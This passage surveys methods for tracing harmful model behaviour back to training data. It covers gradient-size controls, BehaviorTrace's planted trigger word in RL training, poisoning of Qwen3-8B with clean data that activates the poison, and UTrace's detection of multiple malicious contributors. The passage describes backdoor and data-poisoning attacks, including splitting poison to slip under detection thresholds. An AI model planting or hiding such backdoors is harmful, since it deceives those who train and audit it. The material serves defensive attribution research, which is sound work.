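| Choosing fine-tuning data for a general-knowledge test | Position-weighted representations | Score of 62.4, against 60.0 for LESS | Useful examples resemble the sample questions |
| Finding unsafe chat examples, 8B model | Representations | AUPRC of 0.989, against 0.627 for LESS | Queries come from the same datasets as the planted examples |
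| The same, with decoys | Representations | AUPRC of 0.585, against 0.442 for the cosine of gradients | Style misleads both methods |
| Tracing altered facts | Cosine of gradients on 1B models, a tie at 8B | Recall at 50 of 0.493, against 0.376 for representations (Pythia) | Gradients include what each text taught, which matters less when representations are good |
| Tracing the use of "himself" | BM25 | Precision at 10 of 100%, against at most 30% for gradients | One word identifies the right sentences |
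| Two-part backdoor, Qwen | TracIn with the answer logit | AUPRC of 0.872, against 0.492 for representations | The logit isolates the wrong answer |
| Two-part backdoor, Llama | Representations, with large swings between runs | AUPRC of 0.626, against 0.464 for TracIn | The model learned the backdoor only partly |
| Finding random wrong labels on photographs | TracIn with the correct class's logit | AUPRC of 0.602, against 0.216 for representations | Representations leave out the label, and the errors share no visible feature |
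| Linking insecure code to broad misbehaviour | Gradients, with no test of representations | AUC of 0.865 (Mistral) and 0.604 (Qwen), against 0.5 by chance | The texts share an effect on the model but no topic |
| Finding the source of invented facts | Trained retriever, with no test of gradients | Recall at 10 of 52.2%, against 37.3% for the best standard retriever | The retriever learned to reject lookalikes |

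## Why gradient scores rank the wrong examples, and how to check

Even when an investigator measures the right behaviour, the top-ranked examples may not have caused it. They often score highly simply because their gradients are large.

### Large losses dominate the scores

If a stands for the scores that a classifier computes before the softmax, the chain rule splits an example's gradient into two factors:

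$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z)=\left(\frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}$$

The second factor is the prediction error, which is why the heron in fog ranked above the planted truck in the last-layer example. It scales the gradient in every layer, not just the last. This especially affects poisoned examples, because networks learn a simple trigger quickly and the 20 planted photographs reinforce one another. The classifier soon predicts all their false labels with near certainty, so each photograph has almost no gradient, even though together they caused the mistake.

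Hammoudeh and Lowd diagnosed this problem in 2022 by training networks to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 photographs, to which they added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros split new zeros almost evenly between the two classes, while networks trained with them classified every new zero as an airplane. The added zeros had clearly caused that answer, so they should have been easy to identify. Yet none of the four standard methods consistently ranked them in its top five, and influence functions tended to rank frogs highly, even though frogs have the opposite label.

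The zeros often had losses several orders of magnitude below those of the photographs. When Hammoudeh and Lowd divided every gradient by its length, the AUPRC rose by up to 25 times and the five highest-ranked examples were all zeros. They then tested normalisation on four published attacks on image, speech and text models. For methods that use only the final model, it improved the results about tenfold in most cases and more than 600-fold in one. Normalising matters so much for these methods because they use gradients from the end of training, when the poisoned examples' losses are lowest. TracIn also uses earlier checkpoints, at which the model is still learning those examples. An attacker who designed poisoned images to get low GAS scores reduced the AUPRC only from 0.73 to 0.68.

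Normalising is still common practice. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar in language models, divides by the length of the training gradient to keep a few sentences from dominating. If the same examples rank highest for unrelated queries, gradient size may be the cause. An investigator can check this directly by ranking the examples by gradient size alone and seeing whether the influence score does any better.

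### BehaviorTrace: a ranking that ignores the query

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) ran this check on a language model trained by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model generates several responses to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and each training step makes the better-scoring responses more likely. These responses, called rollouts, are the training examples. Nautiyal released the check as an open software package, BehaviorTrace.

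The planted behaviour was to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with the made-up word "QZXBT". Nautiyal first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on ten examples of this pairing, then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. In the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus if they contained QZXBT. A tracing method should find the rollouts that received this bonus. In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without such rollouts cut the share of test prompts that produced QZXBT by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

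The table gives each method's precision when its list is as long as the number of rollouts that earned the bonus.

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the planted behaviour (GAS) | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Simplified TRAK | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracInCP | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Expected by chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

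Ranking by gradient size, which uses no information about QZXBT, beat every targeted method on two of the three seeds. All the targeted methods did more than four times as well as chance, but that alone does not show that they succeeded.

The explanation lies in the training algorithm, GRPO, which compares the responses to each prompt with one another. It turns the reward r of each response into an advantage:

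$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If all four responses to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. If one response earns a bonus of 8 and the other three get nothing, the advantages are 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for the others. A bonus of 80 would give the same numbers. The size of a step's gradient therefore depends largely on how many of its groups had unequal rewards, and the planted bonus made them unequal.

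The methods found the steps that trained the model but not the responsible rollouts within them, because Nautiyal's first test used one gradient for each step, which gave all the rollouts in a step the same score. In the early steps that changed the model, 43% to 47% of the rollouts had earned the bonus, so picking rollouts at random from those steps would have beaten every method in the table.

### Fluency, reversals and the trigger token

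To separate rollouts within a group, Nautiyal generated new responses from a checkpoint at step 100 and computed a gradient for each one. The metric was the AUC for ranking responses that contain QZXBT above others from the same group.

Another simple control, fluency, is the average log-probability that the model gives to a response's tokens. It scored 0.724 on seed 2, against 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for GAS. By step 100, between 82% and 93% of responses contained QZXBT, so the model usually gave a low probability to responses without it. Any score that rises with fluency will therefore seem to detect the planted behaviour.

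Nautiyal removed this effect in two steps. The first was to change the GAS target to the difference between the gradients of two sentences that were identical except that one contained QZXBT and the other a neutral word. The second was to fit a linear regression within each group and subtract the part of each score that fluency predicted.

| AUC after controlling for fluency | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
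|---|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

A researcher who ran only seed 1 would conclude that the gradient's direction identifies the behaviour and its size does not, while running only seed 0 would suggest the opposite. Results also changed when Nautiyal generated new responses from the same seed 1 checkpoint. The AUC for GAS fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. The 95% confidence interval around the first result (0.548 to 0.700) did not contain the second because it reflected only the variation within one set of responses.

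One signal did hold on all three seeds. Nautiyal took the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone and compared it with a target built from places where the model had actually written the word. The cosines were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295. With a target built from an artificial reply that began with QZXBT, they were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111. So the behaviour is detectable in the gradients, but the rest of the response obscures it when the whole response is scored, much as a long explanation hid the wrong answer letter in the ScienceQA test. It is not yet known whether this method would work for a behaviour spread over a whole response, such as flattery.

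An earlier version of the code had a more basic fault, which was that it kept only the first 65,536 parameters. These covered the embeddings of about 43 tokens and left out the trigger. Scoring only part of a network to save compute risks a similar omission.

BehaviorTrace covers one small model, one training algorithm and a made-up word that a text search would find. The link between gradient size and the bonus also depends on how GRPO scales rewards. But the frog and airplane test shows that gradient size misleads in ordinary supervised training too. Ranking examples by gradient size also takes almost no extra computation once an investigator has the gradients.

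### Gradients that match the format

Normalised gradients can also align for a reason unrelated to the query's content. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from each of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true/false, a choice of four letters, and JSON (a structured data format). This let them compare datasets that shared a task with datasets that shared a format.

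Individual gradients are noisy, so even two examples from the same dataset may have a low cosine. Kim and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the average cosine between datasets A and B by the averages within each:

$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

If the cosines average 0.04 within one dataset, 0.09 within the other and 0.024 between them, the corrected value is 0.024/0.06 = 0.4. The team found values of about 0.4 for different tasks with the same kind of answer, and close to zero for the same questions with different kinds of answer. The pattern held in eight models of 1 to 13 billion parameters.

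It also shows up in the data LESS selected for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where the share of examples with letter answers was 3.7 times as high as in the pool. This may be reasonable when the goal is a better test score, since practice with a format can help. In an investigation of a bad multiple-choice answer, it could cast suspicion on a contributor who only supplied a lot of multiple-choice questions. The remedy is to compare a suspect's examples with clean ones in the same format.

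### Removing an example also removes its curvature

Even with comparable gradients, the influence formula tends to underestimate the effect of removing a training example because it keeps that example's contribution to the Hessian. In the fitted-mean example, it estimated the effect as −1.2 instead of −1.5.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, take that contribution out as well. Let H be the Hessian of the summed loss, H_i the part that example i contributes, and g_i the example's gradient. The ordinary and rescaled estimates of the parameter change are

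$$\text{IF}_i=H^{-1}g_i,\qquad \text{RIF}_i=(H-H_i)^{-1}g_i$$

For logistic regression and similar models, nobody has to invert a new matrix for each example, because the correction reduces to a division:

$$\text{RIF}_i=\frac{\text{IF}_i}{1-h_i}$$

The leverage h_i is the fraction of the curvature in example i's own direction that the example itself contributes. In the fitted-mean example, each of the five numbers contributes a fifth of the curvature, so h = 0.2 and the corrected estimate is −1.2/0.8 = −1.5. This estimate is exact because the squared loss has the same curvature everywhere.

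The correction does not fix the joint removal of 4 and 10. The estimate for 4 is still zero after the division, so the sum is −1.5 instead of the true −2. We have to remove the curvature of both examples at once to get the right answer. The two gradients sum to −6 and the Hessian falls from 5 to 3, which gives −6/3 = −2. Rescaled influence functions skip this joint calculation so that they can estimate the effect of removing any set from one score per example.

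The underestimate grows with the number of parameters per example. Without regularisation, the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of parameters. With 2,048 features and 9,600 photographs, the average leverage would be 0.21, and a typical effect would be about 27% larger than the influence function predicts. Equal leverages would leave the ranking unchanged, but unequal ones can reverse it. If two photographs have ordinary scores of 0.3 and 0.2 and leverages of 0.2 and 0.6, their corrected scores are 0.375 and 0.5.

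Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on logistic regression models trained on image, text and audio features. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual changes with the predicted ones. The rescaled estimates were usually close, while the ordinary ones were too small. On a cats and dogs task, the ordinary estimates also ranked the removed sets in the wrong order. They also added a mislabelled photograph to the training data for a truck and automobile classifier, and the rescaled estimate of the effect of removing it was much more accurate than the ordinary one.

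The theory assumes that the gradients and curvature of different examples hardly overlap. The planted photographs in the running case probably violate this assumption, because they share a white square and a false label. Rescaling is more useful for a single unusual example than for a set of near copies. It also requires an inverse Hessian, which investigators can only approximate for a large neural network. Investigators can check the ranking by retraining after a few removals and comparing the predicted and actual changes. If the predictions are too small by a similar factor each time, the ranking may still be sound.

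### Clean data can activate a poison

Adding up individual scores can also overestimate the examples' combined effect, because it double-counts near-duplicates. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) corrects for this with an extra term for every pair of examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) instead fits a model of the effects of whole subsets of the data, which can represent both redundant examples and examples that matter only in combination.

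Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found an extreme case of examples that matter only in combination. They told a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue number sequences for a user named Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. Another copy, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. When the team added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

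More training does not explain the result. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. Clean lists alone also had no effect. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts, the German answers disappeared.

No fixed scores can reproduce this pattern. Neither the poisoned lists nor the clean lists add anything alone, so both would need a score of zero, yet together they add 72 percentage points. Removing either set from the mixture ends the German answers, so a leave-out test would also implicate the supplier of the clean lists.

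Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears together with a number task, so training cannot tell which of the two goes with German. Regularisation favours the task, which has the larger features and needs a smaller change in the weights. Clean lists show the same task without German and leave the name as the better explanation. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the German habit that the model learns to show for Michael is

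$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Here a and c set how strongly regularisation penalises using the task and the name, and q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

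An experiment with handwritten digits is closer to the running case. The team put a white patch on 500 digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without this patch. The classifier nearly always called new digits from 0 to 4 "7" when they had the patch, but it did so for only 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch. Adding 9,000 ordinary, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 to the training data spread the effect to these other classes, raising the rate to 60.5%. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

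Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and purpose-built data, and enough poisoned data sometimes worked without clean data. Still, their results show that an investigator cannot clear contributor 7 by training a model on contributor 7's photographs alone and finding no backdoor. The classifier may have learned to rely on the white square from the other contributors' ordinary photographs of trucks, cars and ships. Scores should come from a model trained on the full mixture, and they need recomputing when the mixture changes.

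### Chance results and neighbours that match everything

Randomness in training can change a ranking even when the data stay the same. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two examples. One of them received a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Their method compares the gradient similarities of batches that include an example with those of batches that leave it out, and scores the example by how easily a statistical test can distinguish the two groups. They tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on data that included 50 instructions slanted against Joe Biden. Averaged over three runs, it placed more than 60% of the slanted instructions in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS.

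Representations vary between runs too. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained a model for tabular data on 5,000 synthetic tasks and compared the rankings from different seeds. The average rank correlation was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn, 0.78 for TRAK and 0.70 for representation similarity. They also removed the top tenth of each ranking and retrained. The model's average AUC on real datasets fell by 0.012 when they removed the tasks that influence functions ranked highest, compared with 0.004 when they removed tasks at random. It rose by 0.002 when they removed the tasks that representation similarity ranked highest, so the similarity ranking did no better than a random list on this test.

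kNN retrieval with unit-length vectors avoids the problem of gradient size, but some examples are near neighbours of almost everything. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes how these "hubs" turn up in the results for many unrelated queries. *GICDM* (2026), a study of how to evaluate image generators, measured the effect on ImageNet photographs. The most frequently retrieved 1% appeared in lists of five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as the average photograph, and 10% never appeared at all. A hub in the running case could look suspicious for any query, while a poisoned photograph that is nobody's near neighbour could escape the search.

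Four checks catch many of these errors:

1. Run a size-only control. Rank the examples by gradient length without using the query. If the top of this list largely matches the top of the influence ranking, gradient size may explain both. For kNN retrieval, run some unrelated queries instead and discount examples that keep turning up.
2. Run a random control. Draw random examples with the same label and format as the suspects, and see whether the suspects do better on whatever test supports the accusation. kNN retrieval needs this check just as much.
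3. Repeat the analysis with several training seeds and, for a language model, with several sets of generated responses. Look for examples that rank highly in most runs. This applies to both methods, since representations also change from seed to seed.
4. Take the query from a real output, with the trigger and surrounding text intact. An invented query can give a gradient that points the wrong way, and in kNN retrieval it can bring back neighbours of the wrong text.

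## What happens when several attackers contribute data

In the running case, contributor 7 supplied all 20 poisoned photographs. An attacker who controls several contributors could instead divide the photographs among them or submit copies of the same photographs through each one. Several attackers could also act independently. One might plant a white square that makes the model label trucks as birds, another a yellow stripe that makes it label cats as ships, and a third a green dot that also makes it answer "bird".

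If one attacker spread the white-square backdoor across four contributors, all four are responsible for the mislabelled truck, and the investigator should find them all. If four attackers independently planted different backdoors, only the one who used the white square is responsible, because removing the other three attackers' photographs would not correct this mistake.

Defences that work during training also often have limited effect when many contributors are malicious. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, found this for existing defences in federated learning, where contributors keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. They proposed tracing the malicious contributors afterwards instead, which helps only if tracing still works when there are many of them.

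### Why copies defeat removal but not gradient scores

Suppose again that contributors 3 and 7 hold the same 20 poisoned photographs. Rose and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, retraining without either one leaves the backdoor in place. Write L_c(θ) for the average loss on clean examples, L_p(θ) for the average loss on poisoned ones and π for the poisoned share of the training set. Training minimises

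$$L(\theta)=(1-\pi)\,L_c(\theta)+\pi\,L_p(\theta)$$

If a model reaches the lowest possible loss on both the clean and the poisoned data, it also minimises L, and any model that does worse on either does not. Such a model plausibly exists for a backdoor, because only the poisoned photographs contain the trigger, and a large network can learn to treat them differently. The set of best models is then the same for every poisoned share π strictly between 0 and 1. Retraining without contributor 7 leaves that set unchanged, because it only lowers the share from 40 in 10,000 to 20 in 9,000, and the share reaches zero only when both contributors are removed.

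Real training falls short of this ideal, and a model may need a minimum amount of poison to learn a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues poisoned language models, 250 documents were enough but 100 were not. If one contributor had supplied 150 of those 250 documents and another the other 100, retraining without the first contributor's data would have left too few to create the backdoor. The removal test therefore fails mainly when the attackers together supply more poison than they need.

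An investigator could also remove contributors in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. With ten contributors, up to four of them attackers, there are 385 groups to try.

A gradient score at fixed parameters avoids the problem, because the cosine between a photograph's gradient and the query's gradient depends only on the photograph, the query and the parameters. If contributor 7's copy of a photograph scores 0.8, contributor 3's copy also scores 0.8, and removing either copy from the list would not change the other's score.

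The copies still affect the trained parameters. They also affect any score that uses an inverse Hessian, because each copy adds curvature in the direction of its own gradient. Suppose the clean photographs contribute a total curvature of 10 in the white square's direction and each poisoned photograph contributes 1. Doubling the number of poisoned photographs from 20 to 40 then raises the total curvature from 30 to 50, which cuts each poisoned photograph's score by 40%.

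### How UTrace scores contributors

Rose and colleagues built UTrace for contributors who train a model together using cryptographic protocols that keep everyone's data secret. Nobody can look through the training set in this situation, so the method has to identify contributors from gradients alone:

1. During training, it saves up to 50 checkpoints at regular intervals. At each one it computes a gradient for every training example and shrinks it by random projection.
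2. When somebody reports a bad output, it computes the query's gradient at each checkpoint and gives every training example a GAS score, the sum of the gradient cosines weighted by the learning rate.
3. It averages the k highest scores within each contributor's data to get a contributor score.
4. It ranks the contributors by this score, or accuses those above a threshold.

If I₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th highest GAS score among contributor i's examples, the contributor score is

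$$s_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} I_{(j)}$$

Averaging only a contributor's k highest scores keeps the clean examples from diluting the scores of the poisoned ones. Suppose contributor 7's 20 poisoned photographs score 0.8 and the other 980 score 0.05. The average over all 1,000 is 0.065, which an honest contributor with many photographs of real birds could easily exceed. With k = 20, contributor 7's average is 0.8.

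The best k depends on the attack. Rose and colleagues used k = 32 on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, split among ten contributors with about 5,000 each. Values below 16 worked less well. With four guilty contributors, raising k to 64 cut the true positive rate for one attack from nearly 1 to under 0.4, while another attack was easiest to detect at k = 256. In the first attack, each guilty contributor held about 625 poisoned photographs, enough to fill the top 64. The drop suggests that only a small fraction of these scored clearly higher than the clean photographs.

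To set the threshold, the team trained models on clean data and collected ordinary mistakes. They standardised the contributor scores for these mistakes and chose a threshold that only 0.1% of them exceeded.

UTrace saves computation on CIFAR-10 by using gradients from the last layer only. Its scores in this test are therefore close to representation similarity with a correction for the label, averaged over many checkpoints.

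Another shortcut uses plain dot products to choose 512 examples from each contributor and computes cosines only for those. On film reviews, the dot products missed the relevant poisoned examples, so the team scored every review instead. Dot products favour large gradients, which may be why they missed poison the model had already learned.

Once the gradients are saved, contributors can delete their data and the operator can still trace later complaints. Under encryption, preparing the gradients for CIFAR-10 took at least 374 hours, and each trace took 44 to 217 seconds on a local network, depending on the protocol.

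### Results for one to four guilty contributors

Rose and colleagues kept the total amount of poison fixed and divided it at random among the guilty contributors. They tested four attacks on CIFAR-10. BadNets adds a visible patch and a false label. The subpopulation attack mislabels a cluster of similar photographs so that the model misclassifies the whole group. The other two, Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent, are clean-label attacks.

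| Attack | Poisoned photographs | True positive rate, 1 guilty | 2 guilty | 3 guilty | 4 guilty | mAP, 1 guilty | mAP, 4 guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2,500 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.955 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subpopulation | 1,000 | 0.722 | 0.635 | 0.471 | 0.240 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Witches' Brew | 500 | 0.500 | 0.188 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Sleeper Agent | 500 | 0.353 | 0.261 | 0.160 | 0.002 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

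When there were four guilty contributors, the threshold missed nearly all of them in both clean-label attacks, but the ranking remained good. With Witches' Brew, the top-ranked contributor was always guilty, however many guilty contributors there were. The Witches' Brew figures probably come from only about 24 attacks, since 0.014 is about 1/72, or one guilty contributor caught in 24 groups of three.

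The chance level for mAP rises from 0.29 with one attacker to 0.53 with four, so an unchanged mAP is slightly less impressive with four. The mAP of 0.90 for Sleeper Agent is still far above chance.

The competing method in these tests was approximate unlearning, not kNN retrieval. For each contributor in turn, it trains the finished model further to give every class equal probability on that contributor's examples, then measures how much the loss on the query rises. It is less vulnerable to copies of the poison than exact retraining, because it directly lowers the model's confidence on the poison, while retraining only leaves some of the poison out.

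Rose and colleagues analyse a simplified case that shows how its signal weakens. If m guilty contributors hold equal shares of the poison, C is the number of classes and p is the probability of the false label, unlearning one of them changes this probability to

$$p'=p+\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{1}{C}-p\right)$$

With ten classes and p = 1, unlearning the only guilty contributor lowers the probability to 0.1 and raises the loss from 0 to 2.30. Unlearning one guilty contributor raises the loss by 0.60 if there are two, and by 0.25 if there are four. Unlearning an innocent contributor leaves the loss at 0, so guilty contributors can still rank above innocent ones even though the increase in loss is much smaller.

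The experiments mostly fit this analysis. For the subpopulation attack, unlearning's true positive rate fell from 0.92 with one guilty contributor to 0.02 with four, a steeper drop than UTrace's. The attack draws its poison repeatedly from a small pool of photographs, so several guilty contributors probably held the same ones. But on Sleeper Agent, unlearning did better than UTrace at every number of guilty contributors, with an mAP of at least 0.98. On BadNets, unlearning flagged every guilty contributor, but when there was only one, it also flagged 2.5% of the innocent contributors, about 25 times the intended rate.

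The formula also predicts that unlearning will work less well when the model starts out unsure of the false label. If p is 0.2, unlearning one of four guilty contributors lowers it to 0.175 and raises the loss by just 0.13. Rose and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the labels of the BadNets poison. Unlearning's mAP fell to 0.65 with one guilty contributor and 0.54 with four, which is about chance, while UTrace stayed above 0.99. In another variant, the trigger moved every class to a different wrong class. UTrace still ranked the contributors perfectly, but its true positive rate fell from 1.00 with one guilty contributor to 0.78 with four.

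### Why guilty contributors fall below the threshold

The film review tests suggest that the true positive rate falls because the threshold is too high, not because the gradients no longer distinguish guilty contributors from innocent ones. For a trigger based on sentence structure, UTrace ranked every guilty contributor above every innocent one, even when four were guilty. Yet the share of guilty contributors that passed the threshold fell from 100% with one to 59% with four. Results were similar for an attack on clothing photographs that changed only the labels. The ranking stayed perfect, but the true positive rate fell from 0.92 to 0.45.

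Standardisation can cause this through an effect called masking, in which outliers hide one another. The usual way to standardise a score is to subtract the average of all the scores and divide by their standard deviation. When several contributors have high scores, both the average and the standard deviation rise, so each high score looks less unusual. If g of the ten contributors score 1 and the rest score 0, each guilty contributor's standardised score is

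$$\frac{1-g/10}{\sqrt{(g/10)(1-g/10)}}=\sqrt{\frac{10-g}{g}}$$

This gives 3.0, 2.0, 1.53 and 1.22 for one to four guilty contributors, although no individual score has changed.

This arithmetic is an illustration and does not come from Rose and colleagues. Their BadNets results rule out exactly this kind of masking as the explanation. UTrace caught 95.5% of the guilty contributors when there were four, so the threshold would have to be 1.22 or lower. If innocent scores varied normally, about 11% of them would exceed that, not 0.1%. The team must therefore have standardised the scores differently.

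Masking also occurs, though more mildly, when the investigator uses the median and the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. These measures resist outliers as long as fewer than half the contributors are guilty, and UTrace assumes this is the case. For example, with one guilty contributor, the nine innocent ones might score 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15, 0.16, 0.17, 0.18 and 0.20, while with four guilty, the six innocent ones might score 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.18 and 0.20.

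| Score of each guilty contributor | Standardised score, 1 guilty | Standardised score, 4 guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (strong attack) | 25.8 | 7.6 |
| 0.30 (weak attack) | 5.8 | 1.4 |

With a threshold of 5, the investigator would catch the strong attack in both cases but the weak attack only when there was one guilty contributor. The CIFAR-10 results look similar. BadNets is hardly affected, but the weaker attacks fall below the threshold.

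Splitting the poison among contributors is another possible cause. Suppose an attacker has eight poisoned photographs with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on down to 0.2, all clean photographs score below 0.2, and k is 2. If one contributor holds all eight, its score is 0.85. If four contributors hold two each, their scores average 0.55, no matter which photographs each one holds. The gradients are the same in both cases, but each contributor has fewer high-scoring examples when the poison is split.

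On CIFAR-10, the true positive rate fell furthest for the attacks that used the fewest poisoned photographs, as this explanation predicts. With four guilty contributors, each held about 125 poisoned photographs in the clean-label attacks, 250 in the subpopulation attack and 625 in BadNets. But the attacks also differ in many other ways, so the amount of poison may not be the reason.

The results with 20 contributors suggest that dilution is only part of the explanation. When eight of the 20 are guilty, the guilty share is the same as with four of ten, but each guilty contributor holds half as much poison. The true positive rate for BadNets fell from 0.955 to 0.43, as expected from dilution, but the rate for the subpopulation attack rose from 0.24 to 0.60. More innocent contributors may give a steadier estimate of ordinary scores, which would allow a lower threshold.

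An investigator who suspects several guilty contributors should look at the ranking even if nobody passes the threshold. Once the top contributor is confirmed guilty, the investigator can remove its score and standardise the rest again. In the example with four scores of 1 and six of 0, this raises the remaining guilty scores from 1.22 to 1.41, then to 1.73 and finally to 2.45. Each accusation still needs its own evidence, because someone will always rank highest among the remaining contributors, even if all of them are innocent.

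Rose and colleagues suggest that tracing clean-label attacks more reliably may require several misclassified inputs instead of one. They also note that UTrace could miss an attack whose poisoned examples affect the query only indirectly, by changing how the network's earlier layers process images.

### Independent attackers with different triggers

When attackers work independently, the investigator has to separate the poison that caused the queried behaviour from poison that caused something else. The last-layer formula suggests that this is easier to do with gradients when the attackers chose different false labels.

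Suppose the classes are "bird", "ship" and "truck", and the model gives the query probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. If the query is labelled "bird", the model's error is (−0.05, 0.03, 0.02). Suppose the white-square photographs have the same error. A photograph with the green dot, also labelled "bird", has an error of (−0.05, 0.02, 0.03), and one with the yellow stripe, labelled "ship", has an error of (0.02, −0.05, 0.03). With made-up values for representation similarity, the scores are as follows.

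| Poisoned photograph | False label | Representation similarity | Cosine of errors | Cosine of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | bird | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Green dot | bird | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Yellow stripe | ship | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

The gradient score correctly counts the yellow-stripe photograph as evidence against the answer "bird", while plain kNN retrieval ranks it equal to the green-dot photograph. Keeping only neighbours labelled "bird" would also remove it from the kNN list. The green-dot photograph is a problem for both methods, since its score of 0.49 could easily be higher than any clean photograph's. An investigator might then blame its contributor for the white-square mistake. The risk is greater in the last layer, where the model may represent both triggers as strong evidence for "bird". An earlier layer may keep them further apart.

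*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) tested ten triggers in one CIFAR-10 classifier. Each class had its own pattern of black and white pixels in the bottom-right corner, and photographs with that pattern were labelled as the next class. The poisoned photographs made up 1% of the training set, or 50 per trigger. The ten backdoors coexisted without changing accuracy on clean images, and nearly every triggered test image fooled the model.

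For each of 100 triggered queries, Tailor and colleagues looked for the 50 poisoned photographs that shared its trigger. The test resembles ten attackers working independently, although the data did not come from separate contributors.

| Method | Recall at 50 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| TRAK | 0.009 | 0.189 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.058 | 0.504 |
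| Representation similarity | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| InfoLoss | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| InfoGain | 0.974 | 0.998 |

Representation similarity found almost all the correct photographs, while Grad-Dot and TRAK had recall no better than random. Influence functions often ranked one correct photograph near the top but missed most of the others.

The experiments always used ten triggers, so this result does not show that gradient scores get worse as the number of attackers grows. All the methods used only the final model, and neither Grad-Dot nor the influence functions normalised the gradients, so they may have failed for the reason that Hammoudeh and Lowd identified with a single attack. Tailor and colleagues did not test GAS.

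Two features of the test also favoured representation similarity. Each trigger appeared on photographs of a single class, so a triggered cat only had to match other cats with the same pattern, whereas the white square in the running case appears on trucks, cars and ships. The search seems to have covered only one class at a time, as in the team's removal tests. A random choice of 50 from all 50,000 photographs would give a recall of 0.001, but the random ranking scored 0.011, close to the 0.01 expected from a pool of 5,000. Restricting the pool to one class helps methods that ignore labels.

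### Scoring sets of examples instead of single ones

Tailor and colleagues propose two methods, InfoLoss and InfoGain, that also use gradients, but of a class's score before the softmax rather than of the loss. This avoids the small prediction errors that weaken Grad-Dot. The methods' success shows that gradients from the final model contain enough information to separate the ten triggers.

InfoLoss measures how much more uncertain a model would be about the query if a set of examples were missing. It treats the network as approximately linear around its trained parameters, which makes the uncertainty a variance with a simple formula. Let K be the matrix of dot products between the gradients of the examples in a set S, k the vector of their dot products with the query's gradient, k_q the query's dot product with itself and σ² an assumed level of noise. The variance after learning from S is

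$$v(S)=k_q-k^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k$$

and the information lost by removing a set R from the full training set D is

$$\text{InfoLoss}(R)=\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{v(D\setminus R)}{v(D)}$$

Conversely, InfoGain measures how much uncertainty the model would lose by learning from the chosen examples alone. When the assumed noise is large, the two measures become nearly the same.

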